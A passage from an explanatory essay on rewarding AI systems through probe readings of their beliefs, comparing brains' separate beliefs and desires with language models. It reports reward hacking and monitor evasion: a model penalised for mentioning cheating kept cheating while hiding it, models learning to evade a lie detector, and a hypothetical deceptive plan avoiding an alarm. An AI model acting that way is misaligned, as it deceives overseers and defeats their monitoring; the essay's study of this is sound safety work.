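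Byrnes thinks brains avoid the most obvious failure, in which learning from a reward makes the belief behind it harder to read, because they store beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change when predictions are wrong, and desires change in response to rewards. The innate circuits read a belief, such as "my friend is in pain", and use it to produce a reward. That reward changes what the person wants, but it doesn't directly change how the brain represents the friend's pain. In a language model, the same weights hold both beliefs and desires, so training on a reward based on a probe's reading can change the representation that the probe reads.

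A week later, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose deception gains 1 point and setting off an alarm loses 10. A system might already have two deceptive plans, one that sets off the alarm and scores −9, and one that avoids it and scores 1. The reward wouldn't directly create the second plan, but if the system happened to try it, learning would make it more common. People who look away from suffering do something similar. Byrnes says the approach may not work at all but deserves more study.

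To try it, developers would need an AI with separate parts for beliefs and desires. A reader commenting on the essay suggests gradient routing, which might confine the effects of these rewards to the weights responsible for desires. The reader adds that such weights may not exist, or may be hard to create without making the model less capable.

Experiments with related methods have had mixed results. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. Under strong pressure, it continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. The same year, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained language models using a lie detector and found that the models could become either honest or better at evading the detector. More accurate detectors and stronger penalties for moving away from the original model made honesty more likely.

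### Why evolution offers no example of a legible reward

The brain's drives are still largely unmapped, despite the cell atlases. The rules behind them may be short, but a short rule is easy to understand only for someone who has its description.

In some ways, a large neural reward model is easier to study than a small hypothalamus. Developers have its training data, and they can copy it exactly, run it on millions of invented answers, and delete parts of it to see what changes.

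Selection favoured drives that helped animals survive and reproduce, whether or not anyone could understand them. If Del Giudice is right, pressure from parasites even made the brain's signals more complicated, and so harder to understand.

Developers can't rely on natural selection to remove their mistakes, so they have to find a fault and work out its cause before a system does serious harm. A reward they can read makes that easier. This is a good reason to prefer a readable reward, but innate drives provide no evidence for it.
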